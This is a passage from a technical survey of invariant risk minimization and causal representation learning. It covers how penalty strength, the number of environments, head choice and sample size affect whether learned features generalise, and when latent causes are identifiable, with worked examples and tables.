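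The objection about scale applies to this penalty. Multiplying all the features by 10 divides every best head by 10 and the penalty by 100, and the prediction head can undo the scaling to keep every prediction the same. The method as described doesn't limit the scale of the features. Standardising each feature before comparing the heads would prevent this, but the jump at c = 0 would remain and might get worse, because standardising scales a nearly vanished feature back up to full size.

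Zhang and Li trained on three hospital systems and tested on a fourth. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The full method reached 0.842, against 0.819 for ordinary supervised training. Without the distance penalty it reached 0.834, and without the adversarial term 0.831. The distance penalty may have helped, but removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.008 on a single held-out hospital, with no error bars. We also can't tell from these figures whether the heads came to agree or the features just grew larger.

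### What a finite penalty leaves behind

A penalty enforces a constraint fully only as λ goes to infinity. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) calculate how much of an unstable feature remains when λ is finite. They use Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetisation as it warms up. The theory expands the energy in powers of the magnetisation and studies the lowest terms. Wang, He and Cui replace the energy with the training objective.

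Their basic model has one feature X. The encoder multiplies it by p and the head multiplies the result by q, so the predictor's weight on X is β = pq. Apart from a constant, the objective is

−apq + ½(m + λ₄γ)p²q² + ½(μ + λ₂γ)p² + ½μq².

Here a = E[XY] is the feature's usefulness in training, m = E[X²], and γ measures how much the feature varies between environments. The number μ is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters. The model includes two possible penalties for instability, a quadratic one of strength λ₂ and a quartic one of strength λ₄.

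Setting both derivatives to zero, with p and q nonzero, and multiplying the two equations together gives (a − (m + λ₄γ)β)² = μ(μ + λ₂γ). The remaining weight is therefore

|β| = ( |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ)) ) / (m + λ₄γ),

or zero if the numerator is negative. The quadratic penalty lowers the numerator and removes the feature completely once λ₂ reaches (a²/μ − μ)/γ. The quartic penalty only increases the denominator, so some weight always remains.

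Wang and colleagues use a = 0.5, m = 2.25, γ = 1 and μ = 0.2 in one of their tests. With these values, the weight is 0.133 without either penalty. A quadratic penalty lowers the weight to 0.056 at strength 0.5 and reduces it to zero at strength 1.05. A quartic penalty lowers the weight to 0.024 at strength 10 and to 0.003 at strength 100.

The difference arises near zero, where p and q are both small and the benefit of using the feature, apq, is quadratic. A quadratic penalty is of the same order and can outweigh that benefit, but a quartic penalty is too small to do so. Removing the feature at a finite penalty strength also depends on weight decay. As μ approaches zero, the strength needed goes to infinity because of the rescaling loophole, in which the encoder shrinks p and the head enlarges q to compensate.

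A quadratic penalty is useful only if it removes the unstable features first. It removes a feature once the penalty strength passes that feature's threshold, which rises with a and falls with γ. If the unstable feature has the lower threshold, any strength between the two thresholds removes it and keeps the stable one. But a very predictive unstable feature can have the higher threshold, and then no strength removes it and keeps the stable one.

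Wang and colleagues classify IRMv1 as mainly quartic. For one feature, its penalty is the average over environments of (E_e[X²]β² − E_e[XY]β)², up to a constant factor. The lowest-order term is proportional to β² = p²q², and its coefficient is the average of E_e[XY]², which is positive for stable features too. When β is near zero, IRMv1 therefore holds back every predictive feature, as in the dip at a = 0.016. For V-REx, the coefficient is the variance of E_e[XY] across environments, provided that a predictor of zero has the same risk in all of them, so it is zero for a feature with constant E_e[XY]. Penalties that match the average features of the environments are quadratic.

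IRMv1 also leaves some weight on X2 in the running example, with its two inputs. ERM on A and B puts a weight of 0.94 on X2. Minimising the IRMv1 objective lowers this to about 0.46 at λ = 100, 0.12 at λ = 10,000 and 0.03 at λ = 1,000,000. The decline is slow because the weight on X1 can adjust to cancel most of the penalty, and the remaining penalty grows only as the fourth power of the weight on X2.

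The formula is exact for the one-feature model with squared loss. For other losses and networks, the theory is an approximation near the point where a feature disappears. Wang and colleagues tested it on small models with planted stable and unstable features, and the measured thresholds closely matched the predicted ones. The contrast between removal and shrinkage also appeared in small ReLU networks, though at different penalty strengths. Stable features began to lose weight earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, probably because chance differences between small samples look like instability.

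In the cleanest of these experiments, the penalties used the true value of γ for every feature. A developer would have to estimate γ, and Wang and colleagues note that a finite set of training environments does not determine it without further assumptions about causes.

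## Agreement in training that fails on new data

If IRM's penalty is too weak, the predictor keeps some weight on an unstable feature. But even when IRM's constraint holds exactly in training, the encoder may rely on a feature whose relation to the label changes in new data.

### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies this problem in a model with Gaussian features. The label y is 1 or −1, with the same frequencies in every environment. Given the label, the stable features have mean yμ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment, while the d_e unstable features have mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², which depend on the environment e. All the features are independent given the label. The developer sees only a mixture of them that loses no information. Suppose for now that the mixture and the encoder are linear and the data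 are unlimited.

If a feature has mean ym and variance v, its best weight under logistic loss is 2m/v. In this example, two unstable features have variance 1, with means (2, 0) in one training environment and (0, 1) in the other. The last column of the table is for a combined feature, equal to 0.447 times the first plus 0.894 times the second.

| Environment | Unstable means | Best weight on the first | On the second | On the combined feature |
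|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Training | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1.79 |
| New | (−2, 0) | −4 | 0 | −1.79 |

The combined feature has mean 0.894y and variance 1 in both training environments, so its best weight is the same in both. In the new environment its mean is −0.894y, so the best weight changes sign.

Now add one stable feature with μ_c = 0.5 and variance 1, and let the two labels be equally common.

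| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy in the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Combined unstable | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| Both | 84.7% | 29.6% |

All three encoders satisfy IRM's constraint. In the running example, the risk term stopped IRM from selecting an encoder that keeps no features. Here, the same term makes IRM select the encoder with both features, because the combined feature adds information about the label.

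Adding the new environment to the training set would rule out the combined feature and every other use of the unstable features. But adding a third environment with means (1, 0.5) would not help, because that point lies on the line through (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the best weight on the combined feature is 1.79 everywhere on that line.

A direction p in the space of unstable features has the same best weight in every environment if pᵀμ_e = kσ_e² for some constant k. Each environment adds one equation in the d_e coordinates of p. With at most d_e environments and linearly independent means, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a solution exists and that adding it to the stable features lowers the training risk. With more than d_e environments, any linear encoder with a nonzero shared best head gives the unstable features zero weight, barring coincidences like the one above. The best stable predictor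 is therefore IRM's optimum only if there are more environments than unstable dimensions.

They checked this threshold in a simulation with three stable and six unstable features. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy using the stable features, and 99.8% using the unstable ones as long as their means kept their signs. With fewer than seven environments, IRM generally did about as well as ERM on new environments from the same source, and it failed as badly as ERM when the unstable means changed sign. With seven or more, it did far better after the sign change. It occasionally found the stable predictor with only six, perhaps because the misleading solution is then a single point that the optimiser can miss. Training was also unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate.

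### Counting environments in other ways

Theorem 9 of the IRM paper gives a sufficient number of training environments for linear encoders in regression, where the label is a linear function of the stable features plus noise. Suppose there are d inputs and the encoder has rank r, meaning it outputs r independent combinations of them. If the same head is best in more than d − r + d/r training environments, and these environments differ enough from one another, that head is best in every environment.

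With nine inputs and an encoder that keeps three stable features, Theorem 9 requires more than nine environments, whereas the Gaussian threshold is more than six. Theorem 9 makes weaker assumptions, since the features need not be Gaussian and the unstable ones can depend on the label's noise in any way. But it does not establish which rank IRM will choose, and for the rank-one encoder that IRMv1 uses, the requirement rises to more than 17 environments. The theorem's condition is also sufficient but not necessary. In the running example, with two inputs and rank one, the condition is more than three environments, but A and B were enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that their Gaussian threshold is both necessary and sufficient in their model.

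Some methods need fewer environments because they use more information than the best heads alone. Invariant-feature subspace recovery compares the means or covariances of the features within each class. In the Gaussian model, the within-class covariances of two environments differ only along the unstable features. If σ_e² is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, two environments are enough to identify every unstable direction, however many there are. In the example above, both variances are 1, so the covariances give no information. The means differ along the direction (2, −1), and the perpendicular direction is again the misleading combination. Comparing means therefore requires d_e + 1 environments, the same as IRM.

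The comparison also assumes that stable features have the same distribution within each class in every environment. A feature that keeps its relation to the label but becomes more variable, as X1 does between A and B, would look unstable.

Fewer training environments can also be enough when probabilities vary smoothly across environments. Kamath and colleagues consider finitely many inputs and labels whose probabilities are analytic functions of some parameters, meaning that each function has a convergent power series around every point. For almost any two training environments, an unrestricted head that is best in both is then best in the whole family. The corresponding result for linear heads requires a whole range of training environments. Continuity alone is not enough, because the probabilities could follow one pattern throughout the training range and another outside it. A developer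 can rarely verify that probabilities vary analytically across hospitals or countries.

### What a linear head overlooks

More environments do not help in another example from Kamath and colleagues, a simplified form of Colored MNIST. The label Y, the shape X1 and the colour X2 each take the value 1 or −1. X1 equals Y with its sign flipped with probability α, and X2 equals Y with its sign flipped with probability β_e. The training environments have (α, β_e) = (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), and the test environment has (0.1, 0.9). The loss is half the squared error.

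| Method | Prediction at X1 = 1, X2 = 1 | At X1 = 1, X2 = −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with unrestricted heads | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with linear heads | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Reversing both inputs reverses the sign of each prediction. With linear heads, IRM relies on colour even more than ERM does, and its test loss is the highest of the three.

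A short calculation shows why. Each predictor in the table has the form f = aX1 + bX2. A linear head of 1 is best when E_e[f²] = E_e[fY], which here becomes

a² + b² − 0.8a + (1.6a − 1)b(1 − 2β_e) = 0.

If this equation holds at two values of β_e, then (1.6a − 1)b must be zero. Either b = 0, which leaves the predictors 0.8X1 and zero, or a = 0.625, which gives b = ±0.33. The predictor with b = 0.33 satisfies the equation at every β_e, so adding environments from this family cannot rule it out. When the average β_e is below about 0.29, this predictor also has a lower training loss than 0.8X1, so IRM with linear heads selects it.

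This predictor is wrong at every output value. In the first training environment, it predicts 0.96 where the average label is 0.95, and 0.29 where the average label is 0.38. In the second, the average labels for the same outputs are 0.93 and 0.50. The larger output is too high and the smaller one too low in both environments, so no rescaling corrects both errors. An unrestricted head can correct each error separately, but the corrections differ between the environments, so full IRM rejects the predictor.

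Repeating the calculation for other values of α shows that these extra solutions exist only when α is below about 0.146. The original Colored MNIST has α = 0.25, so experiments on it could not have revealed the problem. Theorem 9 of the IRM paper also does not cover this example, because a random flip is not independent additive noise.

Kamath and colleagues tested the new settings on coloured digits with a small neural network, trying 100 random choices of hyperparameters. The exact solutions predict that IRMv1 would do worse than ERM, but it only lost its advantage, and the two had about the same test loss. When the network processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit example, IRMv1 did worse relative to ERM.

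One remedy is to compare the average label at each output value, as the calibration penalty of Wald and colleagues does. Kamath and colleagues call for practical versions of IRM with nonlinear heads. But even with unrestricted heads, there can be more than one shared predictor. In another of their examples, two such predictors are 0.3X1, with a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and 0.3X2, with a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ can lie anywhere between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects 0.3X2, whose loss rises to almost 0.50 in the worst environment.

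The loss changes because X2 becomes zero more often. Invariance still holds, since the conditional distribution of the label given the chosen feature is the same in every environment. Requiring the joint distribution of the label and feature to stay the same would exclude 0.3X2, but it would also exclude every feature when label frequencies change.

### Encoders that change away from the training data

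The encoders so far have been linear or had only a few possible inputs. A nonlinear encoder can use one set of features near the training examples and another elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues build such an encoder in their Gaussian model.

Suppose there are 100 unstable features, each with variance 1. An example then usually lies about 10 from its class mean in the space of those features. Each class mean in each training environment is the center of a ball of radius 14.1. The encoder outputs only the stable features inside the balls, with zeros in place of the rest, and all the features outside them. The head is the one ERM would fit to all the features.

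At most about four training examples in a million fall outside the balls, by the bound in the paper's Theorem 6.1. On the rest, the predictor is identical to the best stable one, so its IRMv1 penalty is tiny and shrinks exponentially as the number of unstable features grows.

Suppose a new environment has class means at least 45 away from all the training means. With two training environments, the theorem guarantees that over 99.99% of the new examples fall outside the balls, where the predictor is the same as ERM's. If the relation between the unstable features and the label also reverses strongly enough, more than 97% of the predictions are wrong. The 97% figure also assumes that ERM's weights on the unstable features were reasonably good in every training environment.

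The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the IRMv1 objective can be lower for this predictor than for the stable one. If a share p of the training examples falls outside the balls, the ERM head lowers the risk by an amount proportional to p, while the penalty is of order p², so for small p the reduction in risk can outweigh the penalty.

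However, this argument assumes unlimited data. A sample of 10,000 examples would probably include none outside the balls, so the training loss would not favour either predictor. Which one the network learned would then depend on its architecture, its starting point and the optimiser. Gradient descent seems unlikely to construct these exact balls, but a network could well ignore the background in familiar scenes and respond to it in unfamiliar ones.

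Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the encoder can in effect memorise them. In their two-bit example, all four inputs occur in every environment, so an encoder can't restrict its use of colour to inputs absent from training. Full IRM finds the stable predictor in this case.

In response to the idea of broader coverage, Rosenfeld and colleagues say that if the training environments covered the space of possible environments, they would expect ERM or worst-case training to do just as well. That is plausible when the training set includes environments like the later ones. But covering the inputs alone is not enough, since ERM still has a higher test loss than full IRM in the two-bit example.

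### Finite samples

With limited data, the best coefficients can differ between environments even for a stable feature. Kamath and colleagues take three two-bit environments in which α is 0.25 and change the probabilities slightly, as sampling error would, so that α becomes 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. The best coefficients on X1 are now 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, and the only predictor that satisfies the linear-head constraint in all three environments is zero. IRMv1 still returns a nonzero predictor at moderate λ, but its solution jumps to zero when λ is too large. A developer should therefore raise λ only as the sample grows, but Kamath and colleagues do not give a rate.

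*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the constraint, requiring only that the squared gradient in the IRMv1 penalty, averaged over environments, be at most ε. The number of examples that ERM or IRM needs then depends on the kind of shift.

Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor as the data increase, and the bounds on how many examples they need are similar. If the inputs include effects of the label or share hidden causes with it, ERM can approach the wrong predictor no matter how much data it has. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within a distance of order √ε of the right predictor, using a number of examples that grows as 1/ε², so halving the distance takes about 16 times as many examples.

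That guarantee also requires on the order of nᵖ environments for n inputs and a polynomial of degree p, so a quadratic model with ten inputs would need on the order of a hundred. The bounds in their summary also assume a finite set of candidate encoders. They are upper limits, so they do not give the number of examples needed in a particular case.

Ahuja and colleagues compared IRM with ERM on four versions of Colored MNIST. IRM did much better on new data in the three versions where colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. In the fourth, the way examples were selected linked colour to the label, but the label still depended only on the image. This is covariate shift, and neither method was clearly better. They suggest that many real datasets resemble the fourth, because people label the images by looking at them.

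### Large networks

If a network is large enough to fit every training example, the penalty can become small without agreement on stable features. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training risk is at most δ, the squared gradient in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the gradient changes as the head changes.

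A network that has memorised the training labels has almost no penalty, whichever features it used. Its risk is close to zero and cannot be negative. If the slope of the risk can change only gradually, a small step down a steep slope would take the risk below zero, so the slope must be small, and so must the penalty. Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-case training has the same difficulty.

In 2021 Ahuja and other researchers proposed a remedy based on the *information bottleneck*, the principle that an encoder should keep as little information about its input as it can while still predicting the label. Yoshida and Slavakis describe this version of IRM as applying the principle directly to the encoder. Limiting the information helps if the stable features already determine the label, because an unstable feature then adds information about the input but none about the label. It may not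 help in the Gaussian example, where the combined unstable feature predicts the label better than the stable feature does. An encoder that could keep only one of them would keep the unstable one.

Yoshida and Slavakis apply risk extrapolation to the IRMv1 penalty instead of the risk. IRMv1 averages the gradient over an environment's examples and then squares it. They square each example's gradient before averaging and call the result J_e. Like the risk, J_e is an ordinary average over the data, so negative weights can extrapolate it in the same way. Their mm-IRMv1 penalises the largest weighted sum of the J_e, where the weights add up to 1 and can be negative down to a chosen limit. Their v-IRMv1 penalises the sum of the J_e plus a multiple of their variance.

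J_e is never smaller than the IRMv1 penalty, and it can be large even when that penalty is zero. In the running example, the predictor X1 has an IRMv1 penalty of zero in both environments, but under squared loss its J_e is 4s²σ², which is 400 in A and 1,600 in B. Reducing the output to slightly below X1 lowers both values. The new penalties therefore grow with output size and label noise even when the heads agree, and some of their benefit may come from keeping outputs small.

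Yoshida and Slavakis first tested the method on a version of the running example with five causes and five effects. They measured the mean squared error of the weights on the causes, where each true weight is 1. The two training environments differed only in the standard deviation of their noise, which was 0.2 in one and took one of three values in the other.

| Noise levels in training | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
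|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

The errors increase as the environments become more alike. With noise levels of 0.2 and 0.6, even mm-IRMv1 does no better than setting all the weights to zero, which gives an error of 1. The results in the first row varied widely between runs.

In image tests with the standard network ResNet-18, v-IRMv1 raised test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%, while ERM reached 30.9%. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM reached 76.7%, v-IRMv1 75.9% and IRMv1 75.5%. Two other IRM variants also failed to beat ERM on PACS, with or without the new penalties.

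During the last 50 rounds of training on Colored MNIST, the original IRMv1 penalty was close to zero. The new methods left it higher but had better test accuracy and calibration, so a low training penalty is poor evidence that an encoder has become invariant.

### Shared optimality under another objective

Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, consider shared optimality for an objective other than predicting the label. Maximal coding rate reduction rewards an encoder for spreading out the features of the whole dataset while keeping those of each class compact.

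Zhou and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features and equally common labels. The stable feature always equals the label, and the unstable one differs from it with probability δ_e in environment e. One encoder uses only the unstable feature and turns its two values into two perpendicular unit vectors. In place of a head, Zhou and colleagues look for a matrix that transforms these vectors to maximise the coding objective. They prove that the identity matrix, which leaves the vectors unchanged, is optimal in every environment, whatever the values of δ_e.

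Suppose δ_e is 0.01 in training and 0.99 later. The two classes have only swapped vectors, so the same matrix is still optimal and the coding objective has the same value, because it measures how well the features separate the classes regardless of which vector belongs to which class. But a classifier fitted in training now misclassifies 99% of examples instead of 1%.

This result does not show that IRM would accept the same encoder. If δ_e were 0.01 in one training environment and 0.02 in another, the probability of the label given the unstable feature and the best prediction head would both differ between them. The example shows that agreement is useful only if the objective depends on the relation that has to stay the same.

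When δ_e is positive, the encoder that uses the unstable feature is only near-optimal. The encoder that uses the stable feature scores slightly higher, and every exact optimum in this small model classifies the test data perfectly. The difference in score shrinks to zero as δ_e does. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent would find the unstable encoder.

Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds. In the training pictures, 95% of the birds of each type had the matching background. A ResNet-18 encoder trained on these pictures with the coding objective, but without the shared-matrix constraint, had an accuracy of 46.8% overall on test pictures with the opposite background, and only 10.9% for waterbirds on land.

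### Testing a learned encoder

A developer should measure agreement on examples that the encoder has not trained on, because a large network can reduce the penalty to zero on its training examples without producing agreement on new ones. One check is to freeze the encoder, refit a head in each environment and calculate how much the shared head's risk exceeds the refitted head's. Unlike a comparison of the heads' weights, this difference does not depend on the scale of the features.

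If the refitted heads are linear, this check misses the two-bit failure. A better check groups examples by the model's output and compares the average labels between environments. By Kamath and colleagues' result on unrestricted heads, those averages must match wherever the environments share output values. In the two-bit example, the average label at the output 0.29 is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. With 10,000 examples from each environment, this difference is more than three times its standard error, but with 1,000 from each it is about one standard error and would be easy to miss.

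Correcting the predictor separately at each output value would lower its loss by only 0.001 in the first training environment and 0.007 in the second, but by 0.27 in the test environment. A small excess risk in training therefore does not guarantee that the predictor will work on new data.

Calibration error summarises the same comparison in one number for each environment, but this average can hide errors at rare outputs. Which method has the lower error can also differ between datasets. In Yoshida and Slavakis's experiments, ERM had a calibration error of 57.9% on Colored MNIST's test environment, compared with 10.4% for IRMv1. On PACS, ERM had 12.8% and IRMv1 had 14.7%.

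No test on the two original environments, with any amount of data, can show that the combined feature in the Gaussian example is unreliable. Its distribution given the label is identical in both environments, so the average label at every output value is also the same in both. The only remedy is data from another environment. A developer with several environments can test on each one in turn after training on the others.

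The held-out environment must not influence the choice of λ or the stopping time. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original Colored MNIST experiment selected IRMv1's hyperparameters partly by accuracy in the test environment and ERM's arbitrarily. When they considered selecting by the training objective instead, the chosen IRMv1 model had a higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero.

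A developer who suspects that the encoder relies on a particular feature can test this more directly by changing that feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues reversed the unstable means in their simulation, and a developer with photographs could swap the backgrounds while keeping the animals. If the encoder ignores the background, the predictions should stay the same. This test can't detect reliance on a feature that nobody thought to change.

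Labelled data from a new environment can also show whether the distribution of features within each class has changed. Zhou and colleagues show that if the label frequencies stay the same, a fixed classifier's error rate can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new feature distributions of each class, averaged over classes. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In their reversal example, it is 0.98 for both classes, and the error rate rises by 98 percentage points, the most the bound allows. The distance is hard to estimate for a real encoder with hundreds of features, but the bound also holds for the distribution of the final score, which is a single number.

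## What shared heads reveal about latent causes

Even when one head is best in every environment that could occur, the encoder's features need not match the separate causes of the label. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover such causes by reconstructing a few unobserved, or *latent*, variables that are assumed to generate the data. For example, an animal's size and position partly determine the pixels of its photograph. Usually the aim is also to recover the causal relations between these variables.

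A latent variable is *identifiable* if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, determine it. Some ambiguity always remains, since no photograph can show whether height is the first variable or the second, or whether its unit is metres or feet. Let z be the vector of true latent variables. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, distinguish two degrees of ambiguity:

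- *Up to permutation and scaling*: φ(x) = DPz, where P reorders the variables and D multiplies each one by a nonzero number. Every feature then tracks one true variable.
- *Up to an invertible linear map*: φ(x) = Lz for some invertible matrix L. Every feature can then be a mixture of all the true variables.

With two latent variables, the features (−3Z2, Z1/2) meet the first definition. The features (Z1 + Z2, Z1 − Z2) meet only the second.

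### What one label can establish

Suppose that Z1 and Z2 are the causes of the label, that Y = Z1 + 2Z2 + noise, and that environments differ only in how the causes are distributed. On the true variables the head (1, 2) is best everywhere. Now let the encoder output U1 = Z1 + Z2 and U2 = Z1 − Z2 instead. The head (1.5, −0.5) gives

1.5(Z1 + Z2) − 0.5(Z1 − Z2) = Z1 + 2Z2,

which is the same prediction for every input. In general, if the features change from z to Lz, the head (L⁻¹)ᵀw replaces w and every score stays the same. Both encoders therefore have the same risk in every environment, and a comparison of risks cannot tell them apart. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that this also holds in finite samples when the head is the unique maximum-likelihood fit.

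An encoder can keep even less, such as the single feature Z1 + 2Z2. The best head is then 1 in every environment, but that feature does not determine Z1 or Z2. IRMv1 trains encoders of this kind, since its φ is the whole predictor.

So head agreement for one label can establish at most that the features are sufficient for a stable prediction. That is enough for a developer who only wants predictions. But the weights are a poor guide to causes. In the example, both causes raise Y, yet the weight on U2 is negative.

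### Many labels with sparse heads

Lachapelle and colleagues get the missing information from differences between heads. They share an encoder across many prediction tasks but fit a separate head for each task, whereas IRM uses one head for all environments.

Suppose one task's label depends only on Z1 and another's only on Z2. Each head needs one nonzero weight if the features are Z1 and Z2, but two if they are U1 and U2, because Z1 = ½U1 + ½U2 and Z2 = ½U1 − ½U2. If an encoder is related to the true one by an invertible linear map, and each task can be predicted well enough with one nonzero weight, then the encoder must output a multiple of Z1 and a multiple of Z2.

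The main theorem extends this to any number of features. It shows that an encoder recovers the true features up to permutation and scaling if it minimizes the average loss while each task's head uses no more features than the true head does. The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks, with labels that depend on the true features through linear heads. If the features and the heads vary enough to span every direction, the features are identifiable up to an invertible linear map, and two further assumptions restrict that map to permutation and scaling.

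One assumption is that, for every feature, the tasks that ignore it together use all the others. With three features, one task for each pair is enough to satisfy this. The other assumption is that tasks using the same features weight them in varied ways. If the only labels were Z1 + Z2, Z2 + Z3 and Z1 + Z3, an encoder could output these three sums. Each head would then need one weight instead of two, so this mixed encoder would have sparser heads than the true one and would pass the test.

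The theorem doesn't require the latent variables to be independent, which is useful because real ones, such as an animal's height and weight, usually aren't. Developers rarely know how many features each task needs, so the practical method penalises the size of the weights, as the lasso does. This brings back the rescaling problem from IRMv1, since larger features allow smaller weights. Lachapelle and colleagues suggest normalising the features to prevent it.

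An experiment on sparse heads used 3D Shapes, a set of images rendered from known variables, with labels that were noisy sums of a few of those variables. With a suitable penalty, sparse heads matched or beat the alternatives at separating the variables, even when the variables were strongly correlated. Independent component analysis, which assumes the variables are independent, did much worse when they were strongly correlated. How to choose the penalty is an open problem, because features that mix the variables can predict held-out data as well as features that separate them.

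Separated features can also help the head. In a simulation where only 5% of the features mattered, a sparse head on separated features generalised better than the alternatives when there were very few examples. The advantage disappeared as the sample grew.

### Interventions and other known invariances

A developer can also identify latent variables without labels. The joint density of the latent variables is the product of each variable's density given its direct causes. An intervention on a single variable replaces only that variable's factor. Variables that are not downstream of it therefore keep their distribution, and the ratio of the new joint density to the old one depends only on the variable and its direct causes. Training can use both facts to constrain the encoder, while a reconstruction loss makes the encoder keep enough information about the input. This training doesn't use a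 head, though a developer can fit one afterwards.

Most results of this kind require an intervention on every latent variable. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) prove such a result for interventions that may change how a variable depends on its causes without removing that dependence. One such intervention per variable is enough to identify each variable separately, without a parametric model, if the interventions change the distributions sufficiently.

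Their general theorem covers any invariance, such as an unchanged distribution for some group of latent variables, provided the developer knows which datasets share it. The encoder must keep all the information about the invariant variables and reproduce the invariance in a chosen group of features. Those features are then a smooth, invertible function of the invariant variables alone, though they may mix those variables together. To separate two variables, the developer needs an invariance that covers one without the other. Variables outside every invariant group generally stay unidentified, though they may be identifiable if they are independent of the invariant ones and the encoder is invertible.

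Yao and colleagues place IRM in this framework by treating the risk of a shared best head as the invariance, but this doesn't mean that head agreement recovers causes. Their theorem assumes that any feature depending on a variable outside the invariant group breaks the invariance. The combined unstable feature in the earlier Gaussian example violates this assumption, because it has the same best weight and the same risk in both training environments. Equal risk is also stricter than head agreement, and it excludes the causal head in environments A and B.

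The invariance need not come from a real intervention. In a simulation with the chain Z1 → Z2 → Z3, Yao and colleagues replaced Z2 with draws from another distribution but kept Z3 dependent on the original value of Z2. This change makes no causal sense, but it leaves the distributions of Z1 and Z3 unchanged. An encoder trained to match distributions recovered Z1 and Z3 with R² values of 0.86 and 0.87, while its features explained only 7% of the variance of Z2.

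They also applied the V-REx penalty, which discourages differences in risk between environments, to videos of ants. The task was to estimate how a chemical affects grooming when people had labelled only some of the videos. With a penalty weight of 100, the average bias fell from 100% of the true effect under ERM to 20%, while much larger weights made the predictions worse. This is evidence that the penalty can help answer a causal question, but the experiment did not test whether the encoder recovered any latent variable.

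### Few environments and finite samples

Intervening on one latent variable per environment takes hundreds of environments if there are hundreds of variables. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that a number of environments proportional to log d can be enough for d latent variables, if several variables are intervened on at once in each environment. The developer doesn't need to know which variables those are.

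In this model, the observed data are X = BZ, where B is an unknown matrix with linearly independent columns and the latent variables Z follow linear structural equations. An intervention sets its targets to zero. In environment k, the covariance matrix of X is BΣ_Z⁽ᵏ⁾Bᵀ. Its column space (the set of all linear combinations of its columns) is spanned by the columns of B for the variables still active. The dimension of the space shared by several environments therefore equals the number of variables active in all of them.

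For example, take six latent variables and four environments, and set each variable to zero in a different pair of environments. The covariance matrices then have these properties:

| Environments compared | Dimension of shared column space |
|---|---|
| Any one | 3 |
| Any two | 1 |
| Any three | 0 |

These dimensions imply that each pair of environments shares exactly one active variable. That determines the targets of all four interventions, apart from the names of the variables. It also gives B, up to the scale and order of its columns, because the line shared by two environments is spanned by the column for their common variable. The pseudoinverse of B then recovers Z from X, up to the same scale and order. Ten environments could separate up to 252 variables this way.

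For any two latent variables, some environment must intervene on the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Recovering the causal graph also requires data without these interventions at two noise settings, with a different ratio between the two noise variances for each latent variable. Subtracting the contributions of a variable's direct causes from that variable leaves only its own noise. The method finds the combinations of variables that isolate this noise by looking for directions with the right variance ratios.

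With finite samples, the estimated column spaces never intersect exactly, so Lee and colleagues count directions that lie almost inside all of them. Under their regularity conditions, the typical error per column of B is of order √(r log(pn)/n), where n is the sample size, p the number of observed variables and r the largest number of latent variables active in one environment. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this error takes four times as much data. An earlier bound for interventions on single variables shrank as n to the power −¼, so halving it takes sixteen times as much. Recovering the graph also requires the weakest causal coefficient to exceed a threshold of order d√(log(pn)/n).

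The method depends heavily on exact zeros and noise-free mixing. If an intervention reduces a variable's variance by 99%, that variable's column is still in the column space. Independent noise in every observed variable would give each covariance matrix full rank, so all the column spaces would be identical. The theorem doesn't use labels or heads. It also doesn't cover photographs, because their pixels are not linear functions of the objects they show.

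### The claim that prediction favours non-causal features

In the running example, ordinary training favours the effect X2 only because X2 is the less noisy predictor of the label. *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026) claims far more broadly that training for prediction structurally favours the environment over the system it is meant to model, and that more capacity cannot correct this.

"Environment" has another meaning here. Liu's data are time series with a system variable s, which the modeller cares about, and a background variable e, which Liu calls the environment. Both are part of the state, and e drives s. In the main example,

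- next s = 0.05s − 0.90e + noise of variance 0.05
- next e = 0.98e + noise of variance 0.10

A linear encoder with weights of unit length outputs one number and predicts that number's next value. Liu calls the encoder that outputs only s the causal one, but preferring e here is not a causal mistake, because e is a direct cause of the next s and predicts it better. Liu reports an error of 0.050 when predicting the next s from e alone, against 0.174 from s alone.

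The encoder's own prediction problem has another flaw, which the variances implied by these equations make visible.

| Encoder output | Variance | Prediction error | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 2.31 | 0.174 | 92% |
| e | 2.53 | 0.100 | 96% |
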